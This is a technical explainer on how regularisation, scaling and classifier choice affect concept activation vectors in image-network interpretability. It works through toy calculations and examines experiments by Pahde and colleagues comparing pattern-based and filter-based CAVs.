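The turn is easiest to explain along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Brightness moves both neurons together, so the variance within each group is 1.25 along (1, 1) and only 0.25 along (1, −1). The concept, (1, 0), has equal parts of both. Ridge divides the (1, 1) part by 1.25 + λ and the (1, −1) part by 0.25 + λ. At λ = 0 it shrinks the (1, 1) part five times as much as the other, and at λ = 10 only 1.1 times as much. The same happens in every direction of a larger layer, so ridge suppresses distractors whose variance is well above λ and barely suppresses those whose variance is well below it.

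Raising λ therefore improves alignment but reduces separability. Analysts usually choose λ by how well the classifier predicts held-out labels, which in this layer would lead them to λ = 0, where the angle is worst. With a small probe set, some penalty also improves prediction, so a tuned filter usually falls between the unpenalised and heavily penalised ones.

The conversion is exact only for an optimal filter, so it fails for regularised ones. At λ = 1 the filter is proportional to (1.75, −0.5), and

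$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.75 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is 18.4 degrees from the concept, on the other side from the filter. Some brightness remains in the filter's score, neuron 2 varies with brightness, and so neuron 2 gets a positive entry in the pattern. At λ = 10 the filter is almost exactly right and the conversion spoils it. For ridge regression there is an exact remedy, which is to multiply by Σ + λI instead of Σ, but that only recovers cov(a, t), which we can compute directly. The error need not be large in practice. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, the converted weights of the penalised classifiers still matched the true pattern closely.

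A λ from one publication may not mean the same thing in another. In the appendix of Pahde and colleagues, the penalty for ridge regression and SVMs is ‖w‖, the length of w, whereas the standard penalty is the squared length. Both penalties give the same set of directions as λ varies, because an unsquared penalty of strength λ acts like a squared one of strength λ/(2‖w‖). But the λ values needed to get the same direction differ a good deal. In the two-neuron layer, ridge with the unsquared penalty returns a vector of zeros at λ = 1, which has no direction.

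### Lasso and the choice of neurons

The L1 penalty selects neurons. At the lasso solution, a neuron's covariance with the remaining prediction error is exactly λ in size if its weight is non-zero, and at most λ in size if its weight is zero.

In the two-neuron layer, the covariances with the label are 0.5 and 0. If λ is 0.5 or more, both weights are zero. Just below 0.5, neuron 1 gets a weight of 0.5 − λ, since its total variance is 1. Neuron 2 has a covariance of 0.5 with neuron 1, so its covariance with the remaining error has a size of 0.5(0.5 − λ). It stays out as long as

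$$0.25 - 0.5\lambda \le \lambda$$

which means λ ≥ 1/6. For any λ from 1/6 up to 1/2, lasso therefore returns exactly (1, 0), the concept's direction. Below 1/6 neuron 2 comes in with a negative weight. At λ = 0.1 the vector is (0.5, −0.2), which is 21.8 degrees off, and at λ = 0 it is the familiar filter, 33.7 degrees off.

Lasso finds the right direction here because the example puts the concept on a single neuron. If the concept instead raised two neurons equally and lasso kept only one, the cosine similarity between lasso's direction, (1, 0), and the concept's, (1, 1), would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. For a concept spread evenly over k neurons, keeping only one gives a similarity of 1/√k, which is 0.1 when k is 100. An L1 penalty favours directions that run along a few neurons, while an L2 penalty treats all directions in activation space alike.

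Lasso chooses arbitrarily among neurons that carry the same information. If neurons 1 and 2 are exact copies, the scores depend only on w₁ + w₂. The L1 penalty is the same for every split of that sum into two non-negative parts, so (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) are equally good solutions. A solver that updates one weight at a time assigns the whole sum to whichever neuron it updates first. Ridge returns the right direction, (1, 1), because the even split minimizes the L2 penalty w₁² + w₂².

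When two neurons are nearly identical, small chance differences in the probe set determine which one lasso keeps. Suppose both have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.99, and their covariances with the label are 0.50 and 0.48. At λ = 0.1, lasso gives neuron 1 a weight of 0.4. Neuron 2's covariance with the remaining error is then 0.48 − 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.084, which is less than λ, so its weight is zero. Another set of images might easily swap the two covariances. Lasso would then keep only neuron 2, and the new CAV would be perpendicular to the old one.

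Lasso also never needs more non-zero weights than there are examples. If more neurons than that had non-zero weights, some of their activations would be linear combinations of the others, and we could shift weight among them until one weight reached zero without changing the scores or raising the penalty. With 120 images, lasso therefore needs at most 120 non-zero weights. If a concept is spread evenly over 12,000 neurons, the cosine between such a solution and the concept's direction is at most √(120/12,000) = 0.1.

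Whether lasso sets weights exactly to zero depends on the solver. Captum, an interpretability library from Meta, offers a lasso fitted by stochastic gradient descent, which takes many small steps, each based on a few examples. According to its documentation, the weights may not reach zero.

### More neurons than examples

When there are more neurons than examples, many weight vectors usually solve $w \cdot a_i = t_i$ for every example, even if the labels are random. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out that the shortest of these vectors separates the training data. The ridge regression solution approaches this vector as λ goes to zero.

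*A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) distinguishes two cases for logistic regression without a penalty. When the groups overlap enough for the loss to have a single lowest point, gradient descent finds it. When a flat surface separates the groups, the loss has no lowest point, because doubling weights that separate them makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss. The weights then keep growing during gradient descent, and only their direction can converge.

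Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that unregularized logistic regression, trained by gradient descent on separable data, converges to the maximum-margin direction. A hard-margin SVM returns the same direction, since it allows no example inside the gap between the groups and makes that gap as wide as possible. The two agree because logistic regression weights each example by 1/(1 + eᵘ), which is close to e⁻ᵘ when the signed score u is large. Suppose two examples have signed scores of 1 and 2. Once the coefficients have grown tenfold, the scores are 10 and 20, and the first example influences the next step about 22,000 times as much as the second. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, affect the direction.

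A few examples can determine the direction of the maximum-margin vector. Suppose two striped images have activations (2, 0) and (3, 4), and two plain ones have (0, 0) and (−1, −4). The closest striped and plain images are at (2, 0) and (0, 0), so the maximum-margin vector points along (1, 0). The other two images don't affect this direction, but they do affect the difference of means, (3, 4), which is 53 degrees away from it.

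Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that after s steps the distance from that direction is typically proportional to 1/log s, while the loss falls in proportion to 1/s. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss a thousandfold but only halves the distance. Because convergence is so slow, the starting weights affect the direction found. If they are all zero, every example has the same influence on the first step, and with balanced groups that step is along the difference between the group means. An unpenalised logistic CAV trained this way therefore starts as a pattern and moves towards a maximum-margin filter, and how far it moves depends on the stopping rule.

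The result is specific to plain gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam change the limit. Rosset and colleagues had shown earlier that the limit is also the maximum-margin direction when an L2 penalty shrinks to zero. The constant b can also cause a small difference from the SVM's answer, because many programs treat b as the weight on an artificial neuron whose activation is always 1. The solution then minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖².

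How far such a filter departs from the pattern depends on how strong the distractors are compared with the neurons' combined noise. Write X for the matrix with one example's activations in each row. The shortest vector that fits the labels is

$$w = X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}t$$

where t now lists all the labels and XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of examples. If each of m neurons has independent noise of variance σ², the noise adds about mσ² to each example's dot product with itself and very little to the others. An explicit ridge penalty adds nλ in the same places. The noise therefore acts like a penalty of λ = mσ²/n.

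For the ResNet50 layer with 100,352 activations, 120 images and an assumed noise variance of 0.25, that comes to about 209. A brightness effect that shifts all neurons together, with a variance of 0.5 in each, has a variance of about 50,000 along its own direction, so the filter suppresses it. A distractor of the same strength that affects only 100 neurons has a variance of 50 and hardly tilts the filter. These figures are rough because real neurons seldom have independent noise, but they suggest that in large layers, widespread distractors, rather than those limited to a few neurons, turn the filter away from the concept.

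### Checking the two proofs of divergence

Pahde and colleagues give two proofs that a tilted vector can do better on a classifier's own objective. Both proofs compare two weight vectors that give the groups the same average scores, but one vector's scores have a smaller variance around those averages.

The proof for logistic regression is sound. It relies on log(1 + e⁻ᵘ) being convex, or curving upwards, so spreading the scores out raises the average loss. For example, the average loss is 0.31 for two examples with signed scores of 1, but 0.41 if the scores are 0 and 2. A vector that cancels the distractor narrows the spread and lowers the loss. When the groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, unpenalised logistic regression converges to the optimal filter as the probe set grows, so in the two-neuron layer it is 33.7 degrees off, the same as least squares.

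The proof for SVMs assumes a hard margin. Let D be the difference between the groups' average scores and ς the standard deviation of the scores within a group. The gap between the groups runs from the highest score without the concept to the lowest score with it. Its expected width is

$$\frac{D - 2\varsigma M}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where M is the expected maximum of n/2 draws from a standard normal distribution. M grows without limit as n increases, so for large n the vector with the smaller ς wins. But the numerator eventually becomes negative for both vectors. A negative gap means that the groups overlap, and a hard-margin SVM then has no solution. In the two-neuron layer this happens almost at once:

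| Images per group | Expected gap along (1, 0) | Expected gap along (1, −2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 3 | −0.47 | −0.08 |

The tilted vector has the wider positive gap only with two images per group. This changes when the concept is easier to detect. If stripes raised neuron 1 by 5 instead of 1, the tilted vector would have the wider gap from 7 images per group upward, and its expected gap would stay positive up to about 10,000. The theorem can therefore describe real probe sets of moderate size, but not the large-sample limit in which it is stated. Another toy experiment by Pahde and colleagues shows how much the assumption of a positive gap matters. They placed two clusters 5 apart with equal, uncorrelated noise, so that the best separating direction was the concept's own. The hard-margin SVM still deviated from that direction once the noise was strong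 enough for the clusters to overlap.

The conclusion still holds. The hinge loss is also convex, so the reasoning for logistic regression applies to the soft-margin SVM, the usual kind, which tolerates examples on the wrong side. In the same small example, two signed scores of 1 have an average hinge loss of 0, while scores of 0 and 2 have an average of 0.5. This argument doesn't assume that the groups are separable. The penalty can limit the tilt, since (1, −2/3) is a longer vector than (1, 0).

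### Changing the units of a neuron

As noted earlier, multiplying a neuron's activations by a factor γ divides its weight in an unpenalised logistic filter by γ but multiplies its entry in the pattern by γ. The rule for the filter holds because

$$\frac{w_j}{\gamma}\cdot \gamma a_j = w_j a_j$$

which leaves every score and every predicted probability as it was. The best achievable likelihood cannot have changed, so the new weights are optimal. The rule for the pattern holds because cov(γaⱼ, t) = γ cov(aⱼ, t).

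If a concept raises two neurons by 1 each and we multiply the first by 10, the pattern changes from (1, 1) to (10, 1), a turn of 39 degrees. The concept's true direction turns with it, so their alignment doesn't change. If the neurons had equal and uncorrelated noise before the rescaling, the filter was also (1, 1), and it becomes (0.1, 1), which is 79 degrees from the new pattern.

A pattern suits sensitivity tests because it scales with the activations. In a network with rectifiers, we can multiply a neuron's activations by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's outputs, but the gradient for that neuron falls to a tenth. Zebra image A from the TCAV example had a gradient of (2, −1), so a vector of (3, 4) gives a sensitivity of 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. Rescaling the first neuron changes the gradient to (0.2, −1). If the vector was a pattern, it becomes (30, 4) and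 the sensitivity is still 2, whereas an unpenalised filter becomes (0.3, 4) and the sensitivity falls to −3.94. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get different TCAV scores from a filter but not from a pattern.

For detection, the filter has the advantage instead. Its scores and AUC stay the same under rescaling, while projections on the pattern change because each neuron's contribution is multiplied by γ².

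Penalties break the filter's simple rule because they apply to the weights in whatever units those weights have. In the two-neuron layer with neuron 1 multiplied by 10, the ridge filter is proportional to (0.75 + λ, −5). At λ = 1 it is 70.7 degrees from the concept, compared with 15.9 degrees before the rescaling, and even at λ = 10 it is 24.9 degrees off. Rescaling can also change which neuron lasso selects first. As the penalty weakens, the first neuron to get a weight is the one with the largest covariance with the label, and multiplying a neuron by 10 multiplies that covariance by 10. Scaling all neurons to a similar spread before fitting removes this dependence on the original units, but the analyst must then convert the vector back to those units before combining it with the network's gradients, by dividing a filter's weight by the neuron's spread or multiplying a pattern's entry by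 it.

### What the software fits by default

Many users never choose among these options. Captum's version of TCAV fits scikit-learn's SGDClassifier, a linear classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent, with a penalty setting of 0.01 and at most 1,000 passes over the data. OpenML, a machine learning platform, lists the hinge loss as this classifier's default, and scikit-learn's *Stochastic Gradient Descent* describes the classifier with this loss as a soft-margin linear SVM.

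Captum's default penalty setting of 0.01 is weak. SGDClassifier applies half of this setting to the squared weights, so λ = 0.005 in the notation above. With balanced groups, an SVM returns the difference of means only if the vector (m₊ − m₋)/(4λ) gives no example a signed score above 1. In the two-neuron layer, that vector would give an average signed score of 25. Unless activations are very small, Captum's default therefore returns a direction far from the difference of means and close to a filter that suppresses distractors.

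DetoxAI offers all four classifiers and tries ten penalty strengths for each, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁴. This range includes vectors close to the pattern as well as nearly unpenalised filters, but DetoxAI selects only for the best prediction of held-out labels. Two analysts who both report an "SVM CAV" may therefore have used penalties that differ by several orders of magnitude, and their vectors may point in quite different directions.

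## Experiments in which the concept's direction is known

The derivations predict when a classifier's weight vector should deviate from the concept's direction. Measuring how far it deviates in a trained network requires a known concept direction for comparison. Ordinary datasets don't provide one, so Pahde and colleagues added the concept to the data themselves.

Their largest simulation has 1,024 dimensions. The concept changes only one of them, so we know its direction exactly. One distractor rotates relative to the concept, as in the two-neuron case, and 100 others act along random directions. The pattern-CAV stayed close to the concept at every angle, while the rotating distractor pulled the SVM's vector away, so the effect isn't limited to two dimensions. Like the simulated brain recordings, though, these activations follow the forward model by design.

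### Three datasets with an added concept

For trained networks, Pahde and colleagues prepared three sets of images:

| Dataset | Images | What the network predicts | Concept | Images with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 25,331 | Which of eight kinds of skin lesion a photograph shows | A timestamp written on the image | 1% of melanomas |
| Pediatric Bone Age | 12,611 | Which of five age ranges an X-ray of a hand belongs to | Raised brightness | 20% of the range from 92 to 137 months |
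| FunnyBirds | 6,000 | Which of ten invented classes a drawn bird belongs to | One part of the bird | Every bird of one class |

The timestamp and the extra brightness each occur in only one class, which encourages the network to use them as shortcuts. The timestamp covers a small area, whereas the brightness affects the whole image. The FunnyBirds program draws birds from five parts: beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. In the version by Pahde and colleagues, a particular yellow beak defines each of four classes, and a particular combination of wing shape and colour defines each of the other six. The program picks all other parts at random, so only the defining part reliably predicts the class.

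Pahde and colleagues then took networks that had already learned to classify everyday photographs and trained them further on each dataset. Because they control the concept, they can produce every image x in two versions, one with the concept and one without. The difference between the two versions' activations is the reference direction for that image:

$$r_i = a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-)$$

A CAV's alignment is its cosine similarity to r_i, averaged over all images. Its separability is the AUC of the projections onto the CAV.

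In VGG16, the pattern-CAV had significantly higher alignment than the SVM's vector in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets, although the SVM separated the groups better. Pahde and colleagues repeated the comparison with lasso, logistic and ridge regression, and in other convolutional networks: ResNet18, ResNet50, ResNeXt50, ReXNet100, EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNetV2. They also tested all of these networks except ResNet50 on FunnyBirds. Patterns again tended to align better, while filters tended to separate the groups better.

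In a related experiment on FunnyBirds, most of the filters classified more than 90% of unseen test images correctly but still pointed away from the reference direction, as the theory predicts. Poor training of the classifiers is therefore unlikely to explain the misalignment.

However, the size of the gap depends on the penalty, because a strong penalty turns the filter towards the pattern. Pahde and colleagues tuned the filters' settings on a validation set in that FunnyBirds experiment, presumably for good prediction. The experiments therefore compare patterns with filters as analysts normally fit them, and the gap might be much smaller for a filter tuned for alignment.

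### The alignment measure favours the pattern

The pattern-CAV is a difference of means, and the reference directions are differences between matched images. To see how closely the two are related, we can rewrite the alignment score. With a hat marking a vector divided by its length, the average over n images is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat v\cdot\hat r_i = \hat v\cdot u, \qquad u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat r_i$$

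The score is highest when the CAV points along u, the average of the normalised reference directions. The score cannot exceed the length of u.

Now suppose the analyst fits the pattern-CAV on the same matched images. The difference of means is then

$$m_+ - m_- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i$$

which is the same average without the normalisation. The only difference is that images with longer reference vectors count more. If all the reference vectors have the same length, the pattern-CAV gets the highest possible score, and no other method can beat it.

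In a made-up example, a layer has two neurons and there are two images. The first image has activations of (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it, and the second has (2, 3) with it and (1, 2) without it. Subtracting gives reference directions of (2, 0) and (1, 1). The pattern-CAV is (1.5, 0.5), and its cosine similarities to the two references are 0.949 and 0.894, which average 0.922. The highest average any direction could reach is 0.924.

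It is unclear from the description of the alignment test whether Pahde and colleagues fitted the CAVs on the matched images. If they did, the pattern had a second advantage, because features specific to each image, such as the shape of the mole or the colour of the skin, cancel out between its two versions. Researchers studying rulers in clinical photographs rarely have the same photographs without the ruler. If Pahde and colleagues used separate images, they had to estimate the average change from groups that also differed in other ways, which is a harder test for the pattern.

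Even so, r_i is a sensible reference for some purposes. A sensitivity test estimates how the class output would change if the concept appeared, and r_i is the change in activations when it does appear. A filter with low alignment describes that change badly, regardless of why the pattern succeeds. The experiments therefore give good evidence that ordinary filters miss this direction, and weaker evidence that a pattern fitted on ordinary, unmatched images finds it.

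The highest score any single vector can get is the length of u. The square of this length is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of reference directions, including each direction paired with itself. If adding a timestamp changes the activations differently from image to image, so that two references typically have a similarity of 0.25, then with many images u has a length of about 0.5, and no CAV can score higher than that. Comparing a CAV's score with the length of u instead of with 1 would separate errors in the CAV from variation in the concept's own effect.

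A test that doesn't use matched differences would help show how much of the pattern-CAV's lead comes from the measure. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also addresses classifiers' tendency to capture spurious correlations, and includes the pattern-CAV among several alternatives. It interprets the vectors through feature visualisation, which uses images to show what a direction responds to. This doesn't require a reference direction, but someone has to judge what the images show.

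### What "without the concept" means

In FunnyBirds, Pahde and colleagues replaced the defining part with another chosen at random, because a bird without a beak, for instance, would be an odd counterexample. In their example, a different yellow beak replaces the original. Both beaks are the same colour, so colour cancels out and only the change of shape remains. The reference direction therefore represents having this beak instead of another.

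This lowers the highest possible score. Suppose there are four beaks, and their shifts to the activations, $s_A$, $s_B$, $s_C$ and $s_D$, are equally long and perpendicular to one another. Replacing A with B gives the reference $s_A - s_B$, and replacing it with C gives $s_A - s_C$. These two references have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, because they share $s_A$ but differ in the other term. If all three replacements are equally common, u has a length of √(2/3), or about 0.82, which is the highest score any CAV can get. A vector that points along $s_A$ scores 0.71, because it represents beak A alone, while each reference is the difference between two beaks.

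For the timestamp, the two versions do differ in whether the concept is present. But the difference between their activations also includes whatever the network had detected in the part of the picture that the text covers.

The choice of images for fitting raises a similar issue. In ISIC2019, every image with a timestamp is a melanoma. If the counterexamples come from all eight classes, the groups differ in the share of melanomas as well as in the timestamp, so *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* recommends taking both groups from a single class when the concept is a shortcut. This works if the images with and without the shortcut both represent the class well.

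The size of the error is easy to estimate under simple assumptions. Let s be the timestamp's effect on the activations and c the average difference between melanomas and other lesions. If a share q of the counterexamples are melanomas, the difference of means is

$$s + (1-q)\,c$$

If s and c are perpendicular and equally long, and q = 1/8, the pattern-CAV is 41 degrees from the timestamp's direction. At q = 1 the angle is zero. The matched differences don't contain c, because both versions of an image show the same lesion. Fitting on mixed classes would therefore have lowered the pattern-CAV's alignment in the experiment, so this flaw can't explain its higher alignment.

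### Centring and rescaling the activations

Pahde and colleagues also tested whether preprocessing the activations would let the filters align as well as the pattern-CAV. They fitted CAVs on the last convolutional layer of VGG16 after centring (subtracting each neuron's mean), after max-scaling (dividing by the maximum), and after both. Rescaling improved the filters' alignment on ISIC2019 and Bone Age, but the pattern-CAV still aligned better in every case. It also aligned better in eight other networks, including Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer.

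Centring the activations should not change a filter, because the constant b can absorb any shift and the best weights remain the same. If centring does change the vector, the program probably penalises b along with the weights or stops training early.

In an earlier version of their paper, Pahde and colleagues attribute the pattern's consistently better alignment to the fact that correlation doesn't depend on scale. But the pattern is a covariance, so rescaling changes it. In general, its alignment with the reference stays the same only if the analyst converts the vector back to the original units before comparing the two.

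For example, a CAV of (1, 1) and a reference of (1, 0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.95. If we multiply the first neuron's activations by 10, the vectors become (10, 1) and (10, 0.5), and the similarity rises to 0.999. The second components still differ by a factor of 2, but this now hardly affects the score. Alignment scores are therefore comparable only when they are computed from activations in the same units.

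Differences in scale between neurons may also explain part of the filters' error. Pahde and colleagues measured each neuron's error as the absolute difference between its entries in the CAV and the reference direction, and compared this error with the neuron's variance in VGG16, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0. On ISIC2019 and Bone Age, neurons with higher variance had larger errors in the filter-CAVs but not in the pattern-CAVs.

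A neuron can have a high variance because of a strong distractor or because its activations are large, and large activations alone can produce the result. Suppose a layer has ten neurons on a scale of 1 and one on a scale of 10, all with independent noise and all equally good at detecting the concept. The concept's direction has ten entries of 1 and one of 10, and the optimal filter has ten entries of 1 and one of 0.1. After we scale both vectors to length 1, they differ by 0.22 on each small-scale neuron and by 0.92 on the large-scale one, although the neurons share no distractor. The analysis is consistent with scale as the explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the divergence comes from cancelling distractors.

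### Fewer examples and wrong labels

Real shortcuts are often rare. In ISIC2019, the timestamp occurs in fewer than about 250 images (1% of the dataset), because only a fraction of the images are melanomas. Pahde and colleagues therefore fitted the CAVs with fewer timestamp images, using activations from a late layer of VGG16. The pattern-CAV remained closer to the reference direction than the filter-CAVs.

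It isn't immune to small samples, though. The mean of n images has a sampling variance of 1/n times the variance of a single image. If T is the sum of all the neurons' variances within a group, the expected squared length of the error in the difference of means is

$$T\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of images with and without the concept. This error is mostly perpendicular to the concept when the noise is spread over many neurons, so the alignment with the true direction δ is roughly

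$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + T(1/n_+ + 1/n_-)}}$$

In a layer of 512 neurons, each with an independent noise variance of 0.25, the total noise variance T is 128. If a concept shifts the activations by a distance of 2, the expected alignment between the pattern and the concept's direction is about 0.97 with 1,000 images per group, 0.78 with 100, and 0.37 with 10. A noisy pattern can still be closer to the concept's direction than a filter is, but that doesn't mean a few images are enough to find the direction accurately.

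The experiment with fewer images is also relevant to the concern about matched pairs. If the reference directions always came from the full set of images, a pattern fitted on a small part of that set could no longer equal the average of those directions. Its lead would then depend on how well it estimates the concept's effect on other images, which is what an analyst needs to know.

In a second test, Pahde and colleagues labelled a growing share of timestamp-free images as having a timestamp. The filter-CAVs deteriorated rapidly, while the pattern-CAV's alignment stayed high. For the pattern, a short calculation explains why. If a share f of the images labelled "timestamp" have none, and these are a random sample of the timestamp-free images, the expected mean of the mislabelled group is

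$$(1-f)\,m_+ + f\,m_-$$

Subtracting m₋ leaves (1 − f)(m₊ − m₋), so wrong labels shorten the expected vector but don't change its direction. At f = 0.5 the vector is half as long, so sampling error of a given size changes its direction about twice as much. With plenty of images, the direction is still right.

The same argument applies to a least-squares filter. The total covariance matrix Σ doesn't depend on the labels, and random label errors only shrink every neuron's covariance with the label by the same factor. The filter Σ⁻¹ cov(a, t) therefore keeps its direction when the probe set is very large. This suggests that the rapid decline comes from fitting many weights on few examples. A classifier trained on fewer images than there are neurons can fit the wrong labels as well as the right ones, and mislabelled images have particular influence on an SVM.

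Human annotators seldom make mistakes at random. If they confuse timestamps with rulers, the mislabelled images contain more rulers than the others, and the difference of means moves towards "ruler". Neither the experiment nor the calculation covers errors of this kind.

### Directions found without labels

Pahde and colleagues also compared the CAVs with directions from CRAFT, a method by Fel and colleagues for finding concepts without labels. CRAFT arranges the activations of many image patches in a matrix and approximates it by the product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries. One contains candidate directions, and the other contains the amount of each direction in each patch. Patches that activate the same neurons tend to share a direction.

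They ran CRAFT on the last convolutional layer of the VGG16 network trained on the timestamp data and measured each candidate direction's cosine similarity to the reference direction. The best candidate was closer to the reference than the SVM's vector was, but not as close as the pattern-CAV. CRAFT may have been at a disadvantage because its directions can't have negative entries, while adding a timestamp may lower some neurons' activations. If the true direction were (0.8, −0.6), the best direction without negative entries would be (1, 0), with a similarity of 0.8.

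The SVM scored below both the pattern and CRAFT. CRAFT finds its direction by factorising a matrix, not by computing a difference of means. The reference is itself built from differences, which might explain why the SVM scored below the pattern but wouldn't explain why it also scored below CRAFT.

CRAFT had an advantage because Pahde and colleagues compared all its candidates with the reference and picked the best one. In practice, an analyst would have to inspect the candidates to find one that represents the timestamp, and there might not be one.

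## What the heavily weighted neurons show

An alignment score requires the same images with and without the concept, and most analysts don't have these. They can still check what the neurons with the largest weights in a CAV respond to. Pahde and colleagues did this for the timestamps they had added to ISIC2019. They ranked the neurons by the absolute value of their weights, so a large negative weight counts as much as a large positive one. Each "neuron" here is a whole channel of a convolutional layer.

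Pahde and colleagues illustrated the top neurons with RelMax (relevance maximisation), a method by Achtibat and colleagues. RelMax retrieves the images on which a neuron has the highest relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the network's output. It ranks images by relevance rather than activation because a neuron can be very active on an image and hardly affect the prediction. Pahde and colleagues then zoomed in on the most relevant region of each image and masked the rest.

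For all four filters (SVM, lasso, logistic and ridge regression), the top neurons included some whose images had nothing to do with timestamps. Pahde and colleagues call these noisy neurons. The pattern-CAV's top neurons mainly responded to timestamps, and they accounted for a larger share of the vector's total absolute weight than the SVM's top neurons did.

The evidence is a handful of pictures for one concept, so it doesn't show how often filters pick up noisy neurons. The pictures also come from the group that proposed pattern-CAVs. The good result for the pattern is partly due to its ranking method, which orders neurons by how much their average activation changes with the timestamp, so we would expect pictures of its top neurons to contain timestamps. The result for the filters is more informative, because their ranking doesn't force their top neurons to look unrelated to the timestamp.

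The larger shares are harder to interpret because they depend on the neurons' units. In the previous section's layer with ten small-scale neurons and one large-scale neuron, all equally good at detecting the concept, the large-scale neuron has 50% of the pattern's weight, the largest share. In the optimal filter, that neuron has the smallest share, and no neuron has more than 10%. The pattern looks far more focused than the filter, although the layer contains no noisy neurons.

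### Why an unrelated neuron can get a large weight

A neuron that doesn't respond to the concept can still get a large weight if it helps cancel a distractor. In the two-neuron layer, the optimal filter is (1, −2/3), so neuron 2 holds 40% of the absolute weight even though stripes never change its activation. It is a suppressor neuron, because it gets its weight by cancelling the brightness in neuron 1. Its top images would be bright ones, whether striped or plain.

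Another cause is chance. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) treat a CAV as a random vector, since a different draw of examples would have produced a different one. With 60 images in each group, the difference of means for a neuron that contains only noise has a standard error of 0.18 times the neuron's standard deviation. If all 100,352 activations in the ResNet50 layer were pure, normally distributed noise, about 270 would still differ between the groups by more than three standard errors, and the largest difference would typically be about 0.8 standard deviations. These accidental differences affect patterns too, because they are included in the difference of means.

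The third cause is that a neuron's top images may not show everything it responds to. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a timestamp raises a neuron's activation by 2 and dark hairs on the skin raise it by 5. Timestamps are rare in ISIC2019, so the neuron's top images will probably all show hairs. An observer would call the neuron noisy, but it does respond to timestamps, so its weight is justified.

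A CAV made entirely of such neurons can still be good. If we add up ten of them, each with a different second meaning, a timestamp raises the total by 20 and hairs by only 5. All ten neurons would look noisy in the pictures. Kim and colleagues looked for concepts in combinations of neurons for this reason, so unrelated pictures for individual neurons are weak evidence against the combination.

### Telling the causes apart

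Three measurements distinguish these cases better than the pictures do:

| Cause | The neuron's own difference of means, on new images | Its weight when the classifier is refitted on new samples | AUC on held-out images when its weight is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor neuron | About zero | Stable | Falls |
| Chance fit | About zero | Changes, often in sign | Stays the same or rises |
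| Neuron with several meanings | Clearly different from zero | Stable | Usually falls |

The difference of means has to be computed on images that weren't used to fit the classifier. A neuron that got its weight by chance will show a difference on the original images, because that difference produced the weight. Refitting mainly helps identify these chance fits. It can't identify suppressors, whose weights were stable across datasets in the simulation by Haufe and colleagues.

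In the two-neuron layer, setting neuron 2's weight to zero lowers the AUC from 0.86 to 0.79. In a real layer, the loss from removing one neuron can be far smaller because many neurons may respond to the same distractor. Suppose ten neurons respond to brightness as neuron 2 does, each with its own noise. The optimal filter gives each of them about 5% of the absolute weight, or 49% in total. Removing one lowers the AUC only from 0.912 to 0.909, a drop an analyst could easily dismiss, but removing all ten lowers it to 0.79. It is therefore better to remove neurons with correlated activations together.

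A neuron with several meanings gives the same three results as a neuron that detects something else that often accompanies the concept. Every timestamp in ISIC2019 is in an image of a melanoma, so a melanoma neuron could be mistaken for a timestamp neuron. Inspecting only images with timestamps can help tell the two apart. If the neuron responds to timestamps, the most relevant region in some of these images should be the text, and if it responds to melanomas, the region should be the mole.

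### Benchmarks with known suppressors

Researchers have used suppressor variables, long studied in statistics, to test methods for explaining predictions. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) requires, at minimum, that an important feature be statistically associated with the label. A suppressor by definition has no such association, so any importance a method gives it counts as an error.

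They generated images of 8 by 8 pixels, with the signal and the distractor in the same corners as in the simulated brain recordings by Haufe and colleagues. They made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, and trained logistic regression without a penalty on 800 images from each dataset. They then applied a range of explanation methods and measured how well each ranked the pixels with a signal above those without one, again using the AUC, but computed over pixels instead of images.

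Without any signal, every method performed at chance. The classifier still reached 60% accuracy on its training images by fitting chance patterns, but only 50% on new ones. This happened with more than ten images per pixel, whereas a CAV's classifier often has many more neurons than images.

At the strongest signal, the classifier was almost perfect, but the explanations varied widely. The pattern's AUC approached 1. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single input, stayed near 0.6. So did permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values between examples and records how much worse the predictions become. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory, did moderately well. The classifier's weights and many of the other methods gave considerable importance to the upper right corner, which contains only distractor. Permutation importance rated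 that corner well above the lower left, which contains only signal.

The permutation importance maps were also among the sparsest, and some of the few pixels they highlighted were irrelevant. A vector that puts most of its weight on a few neurons is therefore not necessarily more accurate. Wilming and colleagues add that sparse weight vectors can also include suppressors, because the best prediction may require them. This is consistent with the RelMax pictures, where lasso's top neurons included unrelated ones.

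The benchmark favours the pattern, much as the alignment score does, because it defines the right answer by association with the label. The pattern measures association with the classifier's score, which follows the label closely when the classifier is good. The weights' errors don't depend on this advantage, and they carry over directly to filter-CAVs, where the features are activations instead of pixels.

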